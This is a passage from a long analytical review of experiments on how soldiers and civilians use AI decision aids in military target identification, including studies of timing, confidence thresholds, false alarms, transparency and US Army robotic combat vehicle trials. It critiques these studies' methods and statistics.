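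The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often people accepted the AI's advice when it was right and their first answer was wrong. The advice should have been right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258. Cadets kept their answer in 229 of these, so they switched to the right one in about 29. They had identified 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice round. If their first answers in the test were equally good, about 59 of the 258 were wrong, and they accepted the AI's correction in about half of those. The same calculation for the public, who scored 52% in practice, suggests that they accepted about one correction in five. By this estimate, cadets were much less averse to good advice than the public, as the researchers had originally predicted.

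That correction needs caution, because practice was untimed and the pictures were clear. It also implies that civilians followed wrong advice about 35% of the time when it contradicted a right answer, but followed right advice only 20% of the time when it contradicted a wrong one. That is hard to believe, so the practice score may be a poor guide to how accurate their first answers were in the test. The researchers could settle this by publishing the number of trials in which a participant kept a wrong first answer after the AI contradicted it. They acknowledge that someone might keep an answer out of confidence in their own judgement rather than distrust of the AI.

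It is also hard to call these refusals aversion, because the AI's advice was right at random half the time and so contained no information about the aircraft. A participant who knew this would have ignored all of it. The cadets could only go by the description they read, so it is reasonable to study how they responded. But rarely switching was the best policy with this AI, and it would be a poor one with an AI that was right 95% of the time.

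### Ten seconds or seven

The experiment set short time limits but did not isolate their effect. Horowitz and Kahn, who designed the original version, made rounds harder by both giving people less time and hiding more of the aircraft in the picture. The harder rounds also always came last. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but the cause could have been less time, a less informative picture, fatigue or some combination.

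Neither paper reports results separately for 10 and 7 seconds. Horowitz and Kahn considered the effect of time pressure on reliance well established by earlier research and did not set out to test it.

The time limit applied to the first identification, and neither paper mentions one for the final answer. Participants may have had to look at the aircraft quickly but had unlimited time to think about the advice. In a real engagement, soldiers would have to look at the target and read and check the advice in the same limited time. The ten timed identifications took at most 100 seconds of a survey that the median cadet finished in 12 minutes.

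An experiment on time pressure would show the same pictures under different time limits and apply those limits to the final answer as well. People under pressure might accept more advice because they cannot check it, or they might keep their first answer because reconsidering takes time. Soldiers would follow a machine's mistakes more often in the first case and less often in the second.

The cadets faced no danger, and nobody would die if they answered wrongly or too slowly. They also spent only ten rounds with an unfamiliar AI, which cannot reproduce the complacency that may develop over months of correct answers. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

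The experiment also could not measure how often people fail to act because a machine gives no advice, since participants who received none could not change their answer.

### Why the cadets may have done better

West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and the responsible use of AI, and its theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues think this training probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. They compared cadets with civilians, who differed from the cadets in many other ways, and had no group of untrained cadets.

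The simplest alternative explanation for the gap between the groups is that cadets were better at recognising aircraft, or tried harder. Cadets scored 77% in practice, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. A person who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a source that has supposedly been tested extensively. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice pictures give only a crude measure of skill and effort.

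The civilians and cadets also differed in country, sex and survey year. The civilians lived in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and in Russia and China the survey covered only urban adults. Women made up 57% of the civilians and 28% of the cadets. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when chatbots had become familiar tools. The researchers argue that the three-year gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on technological knowledge. Recognising wings and tails does not require such knowledge, but the study is about how people respond to advice labelled as AI, and those responses could well have changed in three years. American students of the cadets' age, surveyed in 2025, would have made a better comparison group.

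Knowledge of AI might explain part of the cadets' advantage. In the nine-country survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The predicted rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this view, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot are more selective. West Point cadets scored well above the young civilians on AI background, so more of them would be in the selective group.

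The curve shows how often people changed their answers, without separating right advice from wrong. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that people with more AI knowledge rejected more bad advice, more good advice or both. Horowitz and Kahn offer some evidence that AI knowledge made people more selective. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, they looked at cases in which advice turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. The share of these changes that were for the better rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But few people were at the expert end of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both questions on AI knowledge fully correct.

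The later study does not confirm that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. In its model, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. The model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey. Still, something other than measured AI knowledge separated the cadets from the civilians, possibly military training, the academy's selection of applicants or the way the cadets approached the task.

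The cadets' attitudes toward AI are an uncertain guide to how they use its advice. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while clearly more civilians agreed than disagreed. Yet cadets changed their answers about as often for the AI as for the human analyst. Paul Lushenko's 2025 study, *AI, Trust, and the War Room*, used a different method to study military attitudes, a conjoint experiment, in which people judge hypothetical options whose features vary. Kahn and colleagues cite it, along with earlier work on cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, as evidence that military respondents trust AI in theory but take a "conservative" view of how armies should use and oversee it. That view may influence which systems officers agree to adopt, but it does not show what they will do when a system's answer contradicts their own.

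### Deciding whether to shoot

Identifying an aircraft is only one step in an engagement, and people may treat advice differently when the next step is to kill someone. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

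Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

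The Israeli result differs from the one at West Point, where human and AI advice had about the same effect. The stakes may explain this, since misidentifying an aircraft in a survey has no visible victims, while the Israeli scenarios specified harm to civilians. The Israeli participants were also deciding whether to approve a strike, whereas the cadets were revising an answer they had already given. Shereshevsky cautions that the Israeli work is a single study with clear limitations.

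A preference for human information is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than it appears, because it does not show that participants rejected correct advice. If a participant approves 60% of strikes on human advice and 50% when an AI gives the same advice, they may be too suspicious of the AI, too trusting of the human, or too ready to approve strikes from either source. The comparison does not show which is true, so people may still be approving too many bad strikes overall.

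In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used cases with a right answer. They asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to act as gunners at a remotely operated weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and either clicked a mouse to shoot or let the clip run. The stranger might aim a rifle at friendly troops, for example, or just be holding a camera or a phone. The orders allowed trainees to shoot only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

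Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, with a box around an item and a word beside it. The researchers made some labels correct and others incorrect. The labels had no detectable effect on the trainees' decisions. The researchers think the trainees gave the labels little weight because they were confident in what they could see for themselves.

With 81 people and about 970 decisions, the study could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points. Its result is still evidence against the assumption that a soldier will always start from the machine's label. But a gunner watching a person raise a rifle has much better evidence than a Patriot operator watching a symbol on a radar display. The main West Point analysis also used only pictures in which participants could check the answer themselves. We therefore can't learn much from either study about advice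 on targets that a soldier cannot see, which is where an army might most want an AI's help.

*To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller experiment with a robot in the room. Four soldiers, five officer trainees and five other students took firing instructions from a person, a small humanoid robot and a computer voice. They had 20 seconds per target and knew that the instructions could be wrong. The soldiers and trainees waited for the full instruction before firing, while the students mostly ignored it. All the soldiers said they recognised when they should not shoot, yet some fired anyway. Fourteen people are too few to support general conclusions, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the robot produced the highest or lowest workload. The time limit also put little pressure on participants, who all finished in under 20 seconds.

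### How confident an AI must be

In all these experiments, the researchers chose what the adviser told people about its reliability. The US Army has instead asked soldiers how confident an AI would need to be before they acted on its output. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a briefing from the Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory, describes a questionnaire that 22 soldiers answered. They gave the required confidence as a percentage for each of three targets (a person, a four-legged robot and a vehicle) at different steps of the engagement sequence. The laboratory collected its data at demonstrations, mock battles and live-fire events between December 2023 and September 2024.

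Asking about each target separately makes sense because the right threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a commander considers shooting a friendly soldier nine times as bad as failing to shoot an enemy. If *p* is the chance that the target is hostile, the expected harm from shooting is 9 × (1 − *p*) and the expected harm from holding fire is *p*, so shooting is the better choice only when *p* is above 90%. If the target is an unoccupied robot and the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold drops to 50%. Pointing a camera at something does very little harm, so detection can use a lower threshold than firing.

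The rules of engagement can change the threshold too. In a pilot questionnaire, ten soldiers gave percentages under "weapons tight", which allows fire only at targets identified as hostile, and "weapons free", which allows fire at anything not identified as friendly. Under the second rule, a soldier might accept much less certainty from the AI, even with the same software and target.

An agreed threshold could save time, because a soldier could compare two numbers without working through the whole decision again. But this works only if the AI's stated confidence is accurate. Suppose the AI labels 100 objects as hostile, each with 90% confidence, and a soldier with a 90% threshold fires at all of them. If the confidence is accurate, 10 shots are mistakes. If smoke has reduced the share of correct labels to 70% but the display still reads 90%, the soldier follows the same rule and makes 30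 mistakes.

The questionnaires had 22 and 10 respondents, so they are useful mainly for deciding what to ask a larger group. They also record what soldiers believe they would require, which may not predict how they would act, since the West Point cadets' opinions of AI did not match how they treated its advice. A stronger test would show soldiers a confidence figure for each target, vary its accuracy, and count how often they fire.

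Mezzacappa also reports a separate questionnaire, with 88 responses, on what soldiers wanted from the designers of autonomous weapons. They most often asked that the machine be simple to use, be reliable and not slow the unit down. They also wanted kill switches, a display of the system's status and control over its lethality, but they did not want that control to be burdensome. Requiring soldiers to check the AI's confidence before every shot would give them more control, but it would also slow the unit down.

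## Experiments on when advice arrives and what it explains

Checking a machine's advice takes time and is worthwhile only if it catches enough errors. Experimenters can measure both by varying when the advice arrives, how often it is wrong and how much of its reasoning people see. In the experiments below, accurate cues and short explanations mostly helped people without slowing them down, while false alarms and persuasive wrong advice did harm. Most of the evidence comes from small groups of students and other volunteers in simulators, who risked nothing by being slow or wrong.

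### Fast advice and slow advice

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared a fast AI adviser that was often wrong with a slower, more accurate one. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the study, and one of its staff co-wrote it. Seventeen participants wore virtual-reality headsets showing the view from a drone flying over dimly lit countryside. When an object came into view, a marker appeared over it, and the participant had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target". The marker showed red if the AI classified the object as a target and blue if it didn't. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong and that the final judgement was theirs.

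Each person judged about 150 objects with each adviser.

| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the advice appeared | None | About 0.9 to 1.6 seconds |
| How often the AI was right | 78% | 90% |
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Participants' overall accuracy, calculated from the rows above | 79.0% | 87.4% |

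Participants were better at resisting the AI's mistakes when its advice was delayed. Baker and colleagues think instant advice kept people from first looking at the object for themselves and produced "blind compliance", while the delay let them form an impression first. "Blind compliance" is too strong, because these participants still chose correctly half the time when the AI was wrong. With only two buttons, a person who always followed the AI would have scored zero in those cases.

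With the fast AI, participants scored 79%, one point more than if they had accepted all its answers. With the slow AI, they scored less than the 90% they would have achieved by accepting every answer. Out of 100 objects, they corrected about 6 of the slow AI's 10 mistakes but misclassified about 9 objects that it had classified correctly.

The study can't show that the delay itself helped, because the slow AI was also more accurate. Some participants may also have pressed a button before the slow advice appeared, and wrong advice could not have misled those who did. The paper doesn't report how many responded early. The study also had no condition without AI advice, so it can't show how well participants would have done alone. The paper describes the test blocks inconsistently, saying first that all of them used the same poor visibility and later that they alternated between low and high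 workload. A better experiment would compare fast and slow advice of equal accuracy.

### What the brain signals added

Baker and colleagues also tried to use each participant's brain activity to recover what they had seen. Participants wore a cap of electrodes that recorded electrical signals at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). For each object, software measured how the signals at 16 electrodes rose and fell together during the 0.8 seconds after the marker appeared. It learned which patterns went with targets and which with non-targets, using only the objects that the participant had classified correctly. It then guessed whether other objects were targets. This guess may reflect what the participant saw even if the advice changed which button they pressed.

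When the fast AI was wrong, this second opinion was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the button presses. When the slow AI was wrong, the figures were 75.8% and 61.1%. The researchers then combined the answers of two to eight participants into simulated teams, weighting each answer by response time. Adding the brain signals raised the accuracy of eight-person teams from 74.1% to 81.8% when the fast AI was wrong. With the slow AI, four-person teams improved from 85.9% to 92.8%, and eight-person teams already scored 100% without the signals.

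The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the slow AI was wrong on only about 15 of each participant's 150 objects, and the study's 11.7 million simulated team decisions all recombine answers from the same 17 people. Baker and colleagues argue that teams did worse with the fast AI because everyone made the same mistakes. Shared mistakes do limit what a vote can correct, but a simpler problem is that if each member is right only half the time, a simple majority vote will also be right about half the time, even if their mistakes are independent.

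By the paper's timings, the EEG window closed at 0.8 seconds, before the slow AI's advice appeared. The signals could therefore reflect what participants saw beforehand but not their reaction to the advice, although the researchers interpret them as a conflict between what people saw and what the AI told them. The software also selected the part of each session and the response-time limit that worked best for each participant. If it chose them using the same trials on which the researchers then scored it, the results are too optimistic. The researchers did all this analysis after the sessions, so they have yet to test whether the method can help a team while it is deciding.

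### Advice before or after a person's own judgement

Instead of delaying the advice, researchers can make people answer first, as the West Point experiment did. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes this procedure, the judge-advisor system, as widely used in research on AI advice. Researchers can use it to count how often people change their minds, but they need a second group that sees the advice first to show which order produces better decisions.

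In an urgent task, advice may arrive too late to affect the decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for time-critical medical decisions, such as whether a patient needed a blood transfusion. Participants said that recommendations often arrived after they had made an initial decision. When the recommendation was wrong, they had already answered 58 out of 70 times, and they changed only three of those answers, two for the worse and one for the better. Of the 12 answers first given after seeing the wrong recommendation, six were incorrect. That is close to the error rate among the early answers, so these counts don't show that seeing the advice first did any harm. Participants also chose when to answer, and those who waited may have found the case harder.

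Advice can also make people answer when they would otherwise admit uncertainty. In one experiment with more than 800 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice cut the share of responses in which people withheld judgement by 30 percentage points, and adding stakes did not detectably change this effect. Their accuracy fell by about 17 points when nothing was at stake and by 11 when something was. For a soldier, "I don't know" can be a reason to hold fire or look again, so software that suppresses it could be dangerous even if it never recommends shooting.

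A first impression formed in a hurry may be poor. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews models in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. Under time pressure they may settle for less evidence, which makes them faster but potentially less accurate. Neerincx and colleagues recommend planning in advance when people will intervene and limiting how much information they receive at once. An approver with 25 seconds to judge a drone could reasonably look at the picture before seeing the software's label, but 5 seconds may not be enough time to do both.

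### Target cues for a gunner who also runs a robot

A cue that shows a soldier where to look helps at an earlier step, by shortening the search. Graybeal, an engineering psychologist who worked at a US Army research centre, had soldiers search scenes with perfect cues, imprecise cues and no cues. Cues helped substantially overall, but those that pointed slightly in the wrong direction had negative effects.

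The US Army Research Laboratory began studying a harder version of this problem in the 2000s, when the Army was planning an armoured vehicle with a crew of three and no one free to operate its robot. In a 2006 experiment, gunners spotted fewer targets when they also had to operate a robot, and did worst when they drove it remotely. In a 2007 experiment, reliable cues improved their gunnery and work with the robot, but they noticed fewer civilians, whom the system did not point out.

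Chen and Terrence (2008) then made the cues unreliable in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*. Twenty-four students acted as gunners in a simulated vehicle while running a robot and answering spoken questions. Each 15-minute drive took them past ten hostile targets and ten civilians. On-screen icons and a belt of eight vibrating pads indicated the direction of suspected hostile targets.

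For half the students, the system signalled all ten hostile targets but also gave eight false alarms. For the other half, it gave no false alarms but signalled only two of the ten. Both versions were right 60% of the time. The table gives the average share of hostile targets and civilians that the students found.

| Robot task | Hostile, with false alarms | Hostile, with misses | Civilians, with false alarms | Civilians, with misses |
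|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching its video | 77.5% | 60.8% | 32.5% | 58.3% |
| Checking its images as it drove itself | 55.1% | 53.3% | 44.2% | 46.7% |
| Driving it remotely | 64.4% | 50.0% | 31.9% | 41.3% |

Students whose system missed targets still found five or six of the ten hostiles, so they must have found at least three without a cue. That extra searching probably helped them notice civilians too. Students with the other system received a cue for every hostile but still overlooked between a fifth and nearly half of them.

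Chen and Terrence distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is taking no precautions while the system is silent. In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. In this experiment, the effect depended on how well students thought they could control their attention. Those who rated themselves highly did better with the system that missed targets, apparently because they kept searching on their own. Those who rated themselves lower did better with the system that gave false alarms, because they followed its cues, which included every target. Both groups reported similar trust in the system, even though they used it differently.

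The experiment had only 12 students per system, so these differences need confirmation. It also had no condition without cues, so we can't tell whether either system was better than no cues at all. Chen and Terrence cite a 2005 review which concluded that automation tends to be worse than none when its reliability is below about 70%, and both of their systems were below that. The robot task had a clearer effect than the type of error. Average workload scores rose from 61 when students only watched the robot's video to 78 when they drove it.

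The Army is developing similar aids for squads. Soldiers still search drone video by eye, and researchers want software to detect threats in it, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025). *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (2024) cautions that current algorithms perform poorly in complex surroundings that their training data did not cover, and that imperfect aids can increase false alarms and narrow people's attention.

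### When false alarms use up the time saved

The cue counts from the 2008 experiment show how a system can help a gunner find targets faster and still save no time overall. Suppose a gunner needs 12 seconds to find a hostile target without help and 8 seconds with a cue. Over ten targets, the cues save 10 × 4 = 40 seconds. If the gunner needs 5 seconds to check and dismiss each false alarm, eight of them take 8 × 5 = 40 seconds, which cancels the saving. At 6 seconds each, the gunner would lose 8 seconds by using the system.

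In general, if *H* is the number of correctly cued targets, *s* the seconds saved on each, *F* the number of false alarms and *c* the seconds spent on each, then:

net time saved = *H* × *s* − *F* × *c*

A real search aid gives an idea of how small *s* can be. *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (2017) tested software that told 18 people whether to keep exploring a picture or move on. The average time per trial fell from 2.88 to 1.94 seconds, with no loss of accuracy. If each correct cue saved a gunner the same 0.94 seconds, eight false alarms that each took just under 1.2 seconds to dismiss would cancel the benefit of ten correct cues. Dismissing a false alarm could easily take longer, because a gunner can stop searching after finding a target but may have to examine the whole area before deciding that nothing is there.

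The balance gets worse when targets are scarce, as they were for the Patriot crews. With two real targets, the same eight false alarms and the original timings, the system saves 8 seconds and wastes 40. Even when the system saves time overall, it can cause a dangerous delay. If a real target appears one second after a false alarm, the gunner may start looking for it four seconds late, and time saved on an earlier target won't help.

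Designers can reduce false alarms by making the system signal only when it is more certain, but it will then miss more targets. Suppose a stricter setting gives two false alarms and correctly cues eight of the ten targets. The correct cues save 32 seconds and the false alarms waste 10, for a net gain of 22 seconds, but the gunner has to find the other two targets unaided. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on how dangerous those two targets are. The gunner could also save time by ignoring the alerts, but would then lose the help of the correct ones.

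### Showing the machine's reasoning

The Army Research Laboratory also studied whether operators make better decisions when they can see why a machine recommends something. The laboratory's model of transparency has three levels. At the first, the machine shows what it is doing and planning. The second adds its reasoning, and the third adds the outcome it predicts. Researchers can also include the machine's uncertainty. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) summarise the experiments in *Humans and Autonomy*. They worked at the laboratory, and Chen helped develop the model, so their review isn't independent.

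A 2016 experiment used a simulated base defence in which software planned missions for uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles. Participants chose between the software's preferred plan and an alternative in each of 24 scenarios. Incoming alerts supported the preferred plan in 63% of the scenarios and the alternative in the rest. When the display included the software's reasoning, participants accepted fewer bad plans and rejected fewer good ones. Seeing the reasoning did not slow their responses or increase their workload.

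A follow-up experiment the same year tested the effect of showing uncertainty separately and found that it improved decisions, mostly by helping people reject the preferred plan when the alternative was better. In related studies of a small robot accompanying an infantry squad, information about the robot's reasoning increased trust, but adding information about uncertainty did not. Barnes and colleagues conclude that the value of showing uncertainty probably depends on the task and the display. In a simulated convoy, short explanations made operators less likely to accept bad route changes, but unnecessary information hurt their performance.

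*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found in experiments on uncrewed vehicles that transparency helped people judge when to use a system's advice, while information about the system's confidence did not. It cites reviews showing that greater transparency can improve accuracy without slowing decisions. If these results hold for soldiers, an explanation they can check may help them more than a confidence percentage.

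*Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, is the closest thing to a recent replication, and its results were more complicated. The experiment varied the recommendation and the supporting information separately. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. People also decided faster with a high level of additional information than with a medium level. This information improved decisions only when there was also a recommendation, although the researchers had expected it to help most without one. People without a recommendation seemed to scrutinise the information more.

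Explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. People relied on the AI more when it explained its predictions, but much of the increase came on trials where the prediction was wrong, and their overall accuracy barely changed. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower. These results may differ from the Army's because the Army's displays showed plans and predicted outcomes that an operator could compare, whereas persuasive text is written to support one answer, though the tasks differed too.

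### Blaming the wrong adviser

People learn how far to trust an adviser partly by seeing what happens when they follow its advice. That is difficult when the result comes late and reflects several decisions. Parakh and Feigh studied this problem with a naval battle game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), which the US Office of Naval Research funded. Each of 26 players commanded five aircraft and had to defend one carrier while attacking another. Once a minute, one AI recommended how many aircraft should defend and another recommended how many should attack. The player had 30 seconds to decide while the battle continued.

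A game lasted up to seven minutes, so a player might receive 14 recommendations before seeing the final score. The display showed the running damage to both sides, but not which decision had caused it. The defence AI tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived. Players usually scored better if they waited and sent aircraft gradually, because each aircraft could fight for only two minutes after launch. The timing of attacks mattered less.

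After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking later, even when they left their defence unchanged. After a good game, they were much more likely to keep attacking early. Many of them therefore changed how they used the attack AI's advice when the defence advice was hurting their results more. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed losses on too little defence and so held back their attack aircraft as a reserve. This was intuitive, but it left the timing of their defence as poor as before.

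The researchers inferred blame from these changes in play. They asked players how much they trusted each AI and whether it had given bad advice, but did not analyse the answers for this paper. A player could have distrusted the defence AI and still decided attacking later was safer. The researchers defined the best strategy as the one that scored highest in these games, but did not prove that it was optimal. Every player had the same 30-second limit and delayed score, so the experiment can't separate the effects of time pressure, delay and having two advisers.

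Parakh and Feigh recommend displays that show how much each decision contributed to the result, but they have not tested one. A test could give one group that information after every decision and another only the final score, then see which group corrected its defence.

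## Crews of armed robotic vehicles

A robotic combat vehicle is an armed uncrewed ground vehicle that soldiers control from another vehicle a short distance away. The US Army tested prototypes with soldiers between 2020 and 2024, on a live-fire range and in field exercises, where crews faced rough ground, dust and faulty equipment that volunteers in simulators never encounter. In the first trial, most crews shot well, but they had little trust in the robots and did many tasks by hand that software could have done. In 2024, a platoon needed more control vehicles than the Army had planned.

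Despite all this testing, the public evidence is limited. One conference paper gives measurements from four crews, and most of the rest comes from Army press releases, officials' remarks to reporters and a newspaper's summary of a simulation.

### Who did what at Fort Carson

The first trial with soldiers ran at Fort Carson, Colorado, from 15 June to 14 August 2020, according to *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA. Army engineers had converted four M113s, an old type of tracked troop carrier, into armed robots. They had also gutted two Bradley fighting vehicles and refitted them as control vehicles, as Osborn reported in *Army Robot Vehicles Call for Fires in Test, Attack Targets*.

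In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) describe how twelve soldiers divided the work. Four crewed the two control vehicles. The other eight worked in pairs, one pair per robot, with an operator responsible for the robot's movement and a gunner for its weapon.

The operator could drive the robot remotely or set a waypoint and let it drive itself there. Target-recognition software helped with detection, but people decided when to fire. The control vehicle's crew had little part in the driving or shooting during the gunnery runs. Brewer and colleagues suggest that this crew could take over a weapon when needed or guard the vehicle while the others looked at their screens.

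The control vehicle had to stay close to the robots because the radio link needed a clear line of sight. Brig Gen Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, said the link could reach a little over a kilometre on flat ground, and that forest made it very hard to extend. He hoped that relay drones on tethers would stretch it to between 1,500 and 2,000 m. An enemy vehicle approaching at 10 m/s takes 100 seconds to cover a kilometre, so a robot posted 1 km ahead could give the soldiers behind it up to 100 seconds more to decide what to do. The link's short range also keeps those soldiers within a kilometre or two of whatever the robot finds.

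### The gunnery scores

Evaluators timed each robot crew as it engaged targets and scored each engagement from the times. They followed the Army's standard for crews who ride in the vehicle they fire from, under which 70 to 100 points is a pass. The course had ten engagements, and the paper gives scores for seven. The second was offensive and the others were defensive.

| Crew | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Published total |
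|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew 7 | 0 | 5 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 299 |
| Crew 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Crew 3 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 684 |
| Crew 6 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 685 |

Crew 3's scores add up to 689, and the paper's average for the four crews is consistent with that total, so the published 684 is probably a misprint.

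The crews passed 23 of the 28 engagements, 20 of them with a perfect score. They could still meet time limits that the Army wrote for soldiers aboard their own vehicle while operating a robot remotely. However, six of the seven engagements were defensive, and crews 3 and 6 lost points only in the offensive one, so a harder test of remote gunnery would include more attacks.

Crew 7 had four of the five failures. It was the least experienced crew, and Brewer and colleagues say it was slow to identify targets and then took too long to engage and destroy them. The delay therefore arose in steps that the soldiers performed. Inexperience is a plausible cause, though the crew did not improve steadily. It scored 100 twice and then zero in the last engagement, where every other crew scored 100. Brewer and colleagues do not report how much of the delay came from searching, discussing, aiming or waiting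 for the data link, so it is hard to know whether this crew needed practice, a better display or a faster link.

Brewer and colleagues transcribed recordings from inside the vehicles during four gunnery runs and counted perception words, such as "look", "heard" and "saw". These usually made up 6% to 8% of what crews said, but only about 4% in the run with the lowest score. Crews may shoot better when they keep telling each other what they can see, but it is just as possible that a crew that cannot find the target has less to report. Four runs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

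The trial also can't show whether the soldiers would have caught a machine's mistakes. The paper doesn't report how often the target-recognition software was wrong, or what crews did when it was. No crewed vehicle ran the same course for comparison.

### Distrust or unfinished equipment

After the trial, the robot crews rated their vehicle on a scale from 1 to 7. Operators gave it an average of 1.57 for trustworthiness, and gunners gave it 3.50. Operators also rated it 1.86 for safety and 1.43 for its autonomous capabilities. Every average from both groups was below the neutral score of 4.

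The operators' average of 1.57 can't come from four people answering once each, because their average would have to end in .00, .25, .50 or .75. It fits seven answers adding up to 11, so perhaps some soldiers answered twice or served in both roles. If there were seven answers, only five ones, a two and a four would match the published spread, so most operators probably gave the robot the lowest rating on the scale.

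Brewer and colleagues also found that soldiers chose to do many tasks manually and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after substantial training. This looks like algorithm aversion, though the researchers suggest another explanation, that the equipment was at an early stage of development and completely new to the soldiers.

Most of the evidence suggests that operators who took the controls were showing calibrated trust, because the robot had real limits. For safety, the Army had restricted its speed in autonomous mode, so an operator who wanted to move faster had to drive. The sensors could not distinguish a shallow puddle from one eight feet deep, according to Jeffrey Langhout, who directed the Army centre that developed the vehicles. The displays also had technical faults, and soldiers said in their reviews that they were unsure how reliable the systems were.

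The difference between operators and gunners supports the same conclusion. Coffman said the robot's machine gun worked but needed improvement for firing on bumpy ground. Officials admitted that the driving software was not yet good enough, and the soldiers who depended on it trusted the vehicle least.

Gunners distrusted the robot's autonomy, rating it only 2.00 out of 7, although they had not used its self-driving mode. Brewer and colleagues suspect that the operators' opinions had influenced the gunners. If soldiers pass distrust on to each other, a platoon could keep avoiding a feature after engineers have fixed it.

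The trial did not compare the same crews' times and accidents on the same course when they drove by hand and when they used the automation, so nobody can say how many of the soldiers' decisions to take over were mistakes. Later evidence suggests that many were reasonable. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) quotes an Army official who said that off-road autonomy still needed "a lot of intervention where the soldier has to step in". By then, more than four years after Fort Carson, the Army had tried several generations of the software.

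Driving by hand was hard work too, because the operators could not feel the vehicle's movement. Soldiers in a Humvee can feel it sinking into sand or tilting towards a rollover. The operators at Fort Carson had only their screens, and Sgt Matthew Morris, one of the soldiers in the trial, asked for a way to see downward on slopes. Soldiers also wanted to hear the robot's surroundings, since a robot at an observation post might be making a noise that would give it away.

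Officials were much more enthusiastic in public than the operators were in their questionnaires. General Coffman said that the map display, which showed soldiers where they and the robots were, "absolutely blew us away". Operators rated their trust in the systems meant to keep them aware of their surroundings, such as the 360-degree cameras, at 25.9 out of 100. Coffman and the operators were probably judging different equipment.

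### Two control vehicles become three

A second trial followed in Texas in 2022. MilitarySpot's *Soldiers stress test the robotic combat vehicles* (2022) called it the Army's largest ground robotic experiment up to then. By 2024 the Army was trying to decide how many soldiers a platoon of robots would need.

Tests at Fort Irwin, California, early that year had suggested one control vehicle for every two robots. Each control vehicle would carry five soldiers: a driver and two pairs, with each pair running one robot, according to Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required to maneuver Army's early Robotic Combat Vehicles* (2024). In July a cavalry unit tried this arrangement with two control vehicles and four robots on reconnaissance and security missions. The unit found it needed a third control vehicle, so it reorganised and took three to the Army's National Training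 Center in September.

The Army did not say how many soldiers rode in each vehicle after the change. If the third vehicle carried five soldiers like the others, the number of soldiers per robot rose by half.

| Arrangement | Robots | Control vehicles | Soldiers | Soldiers per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Carson, 2020 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Plan in early 2024 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 |
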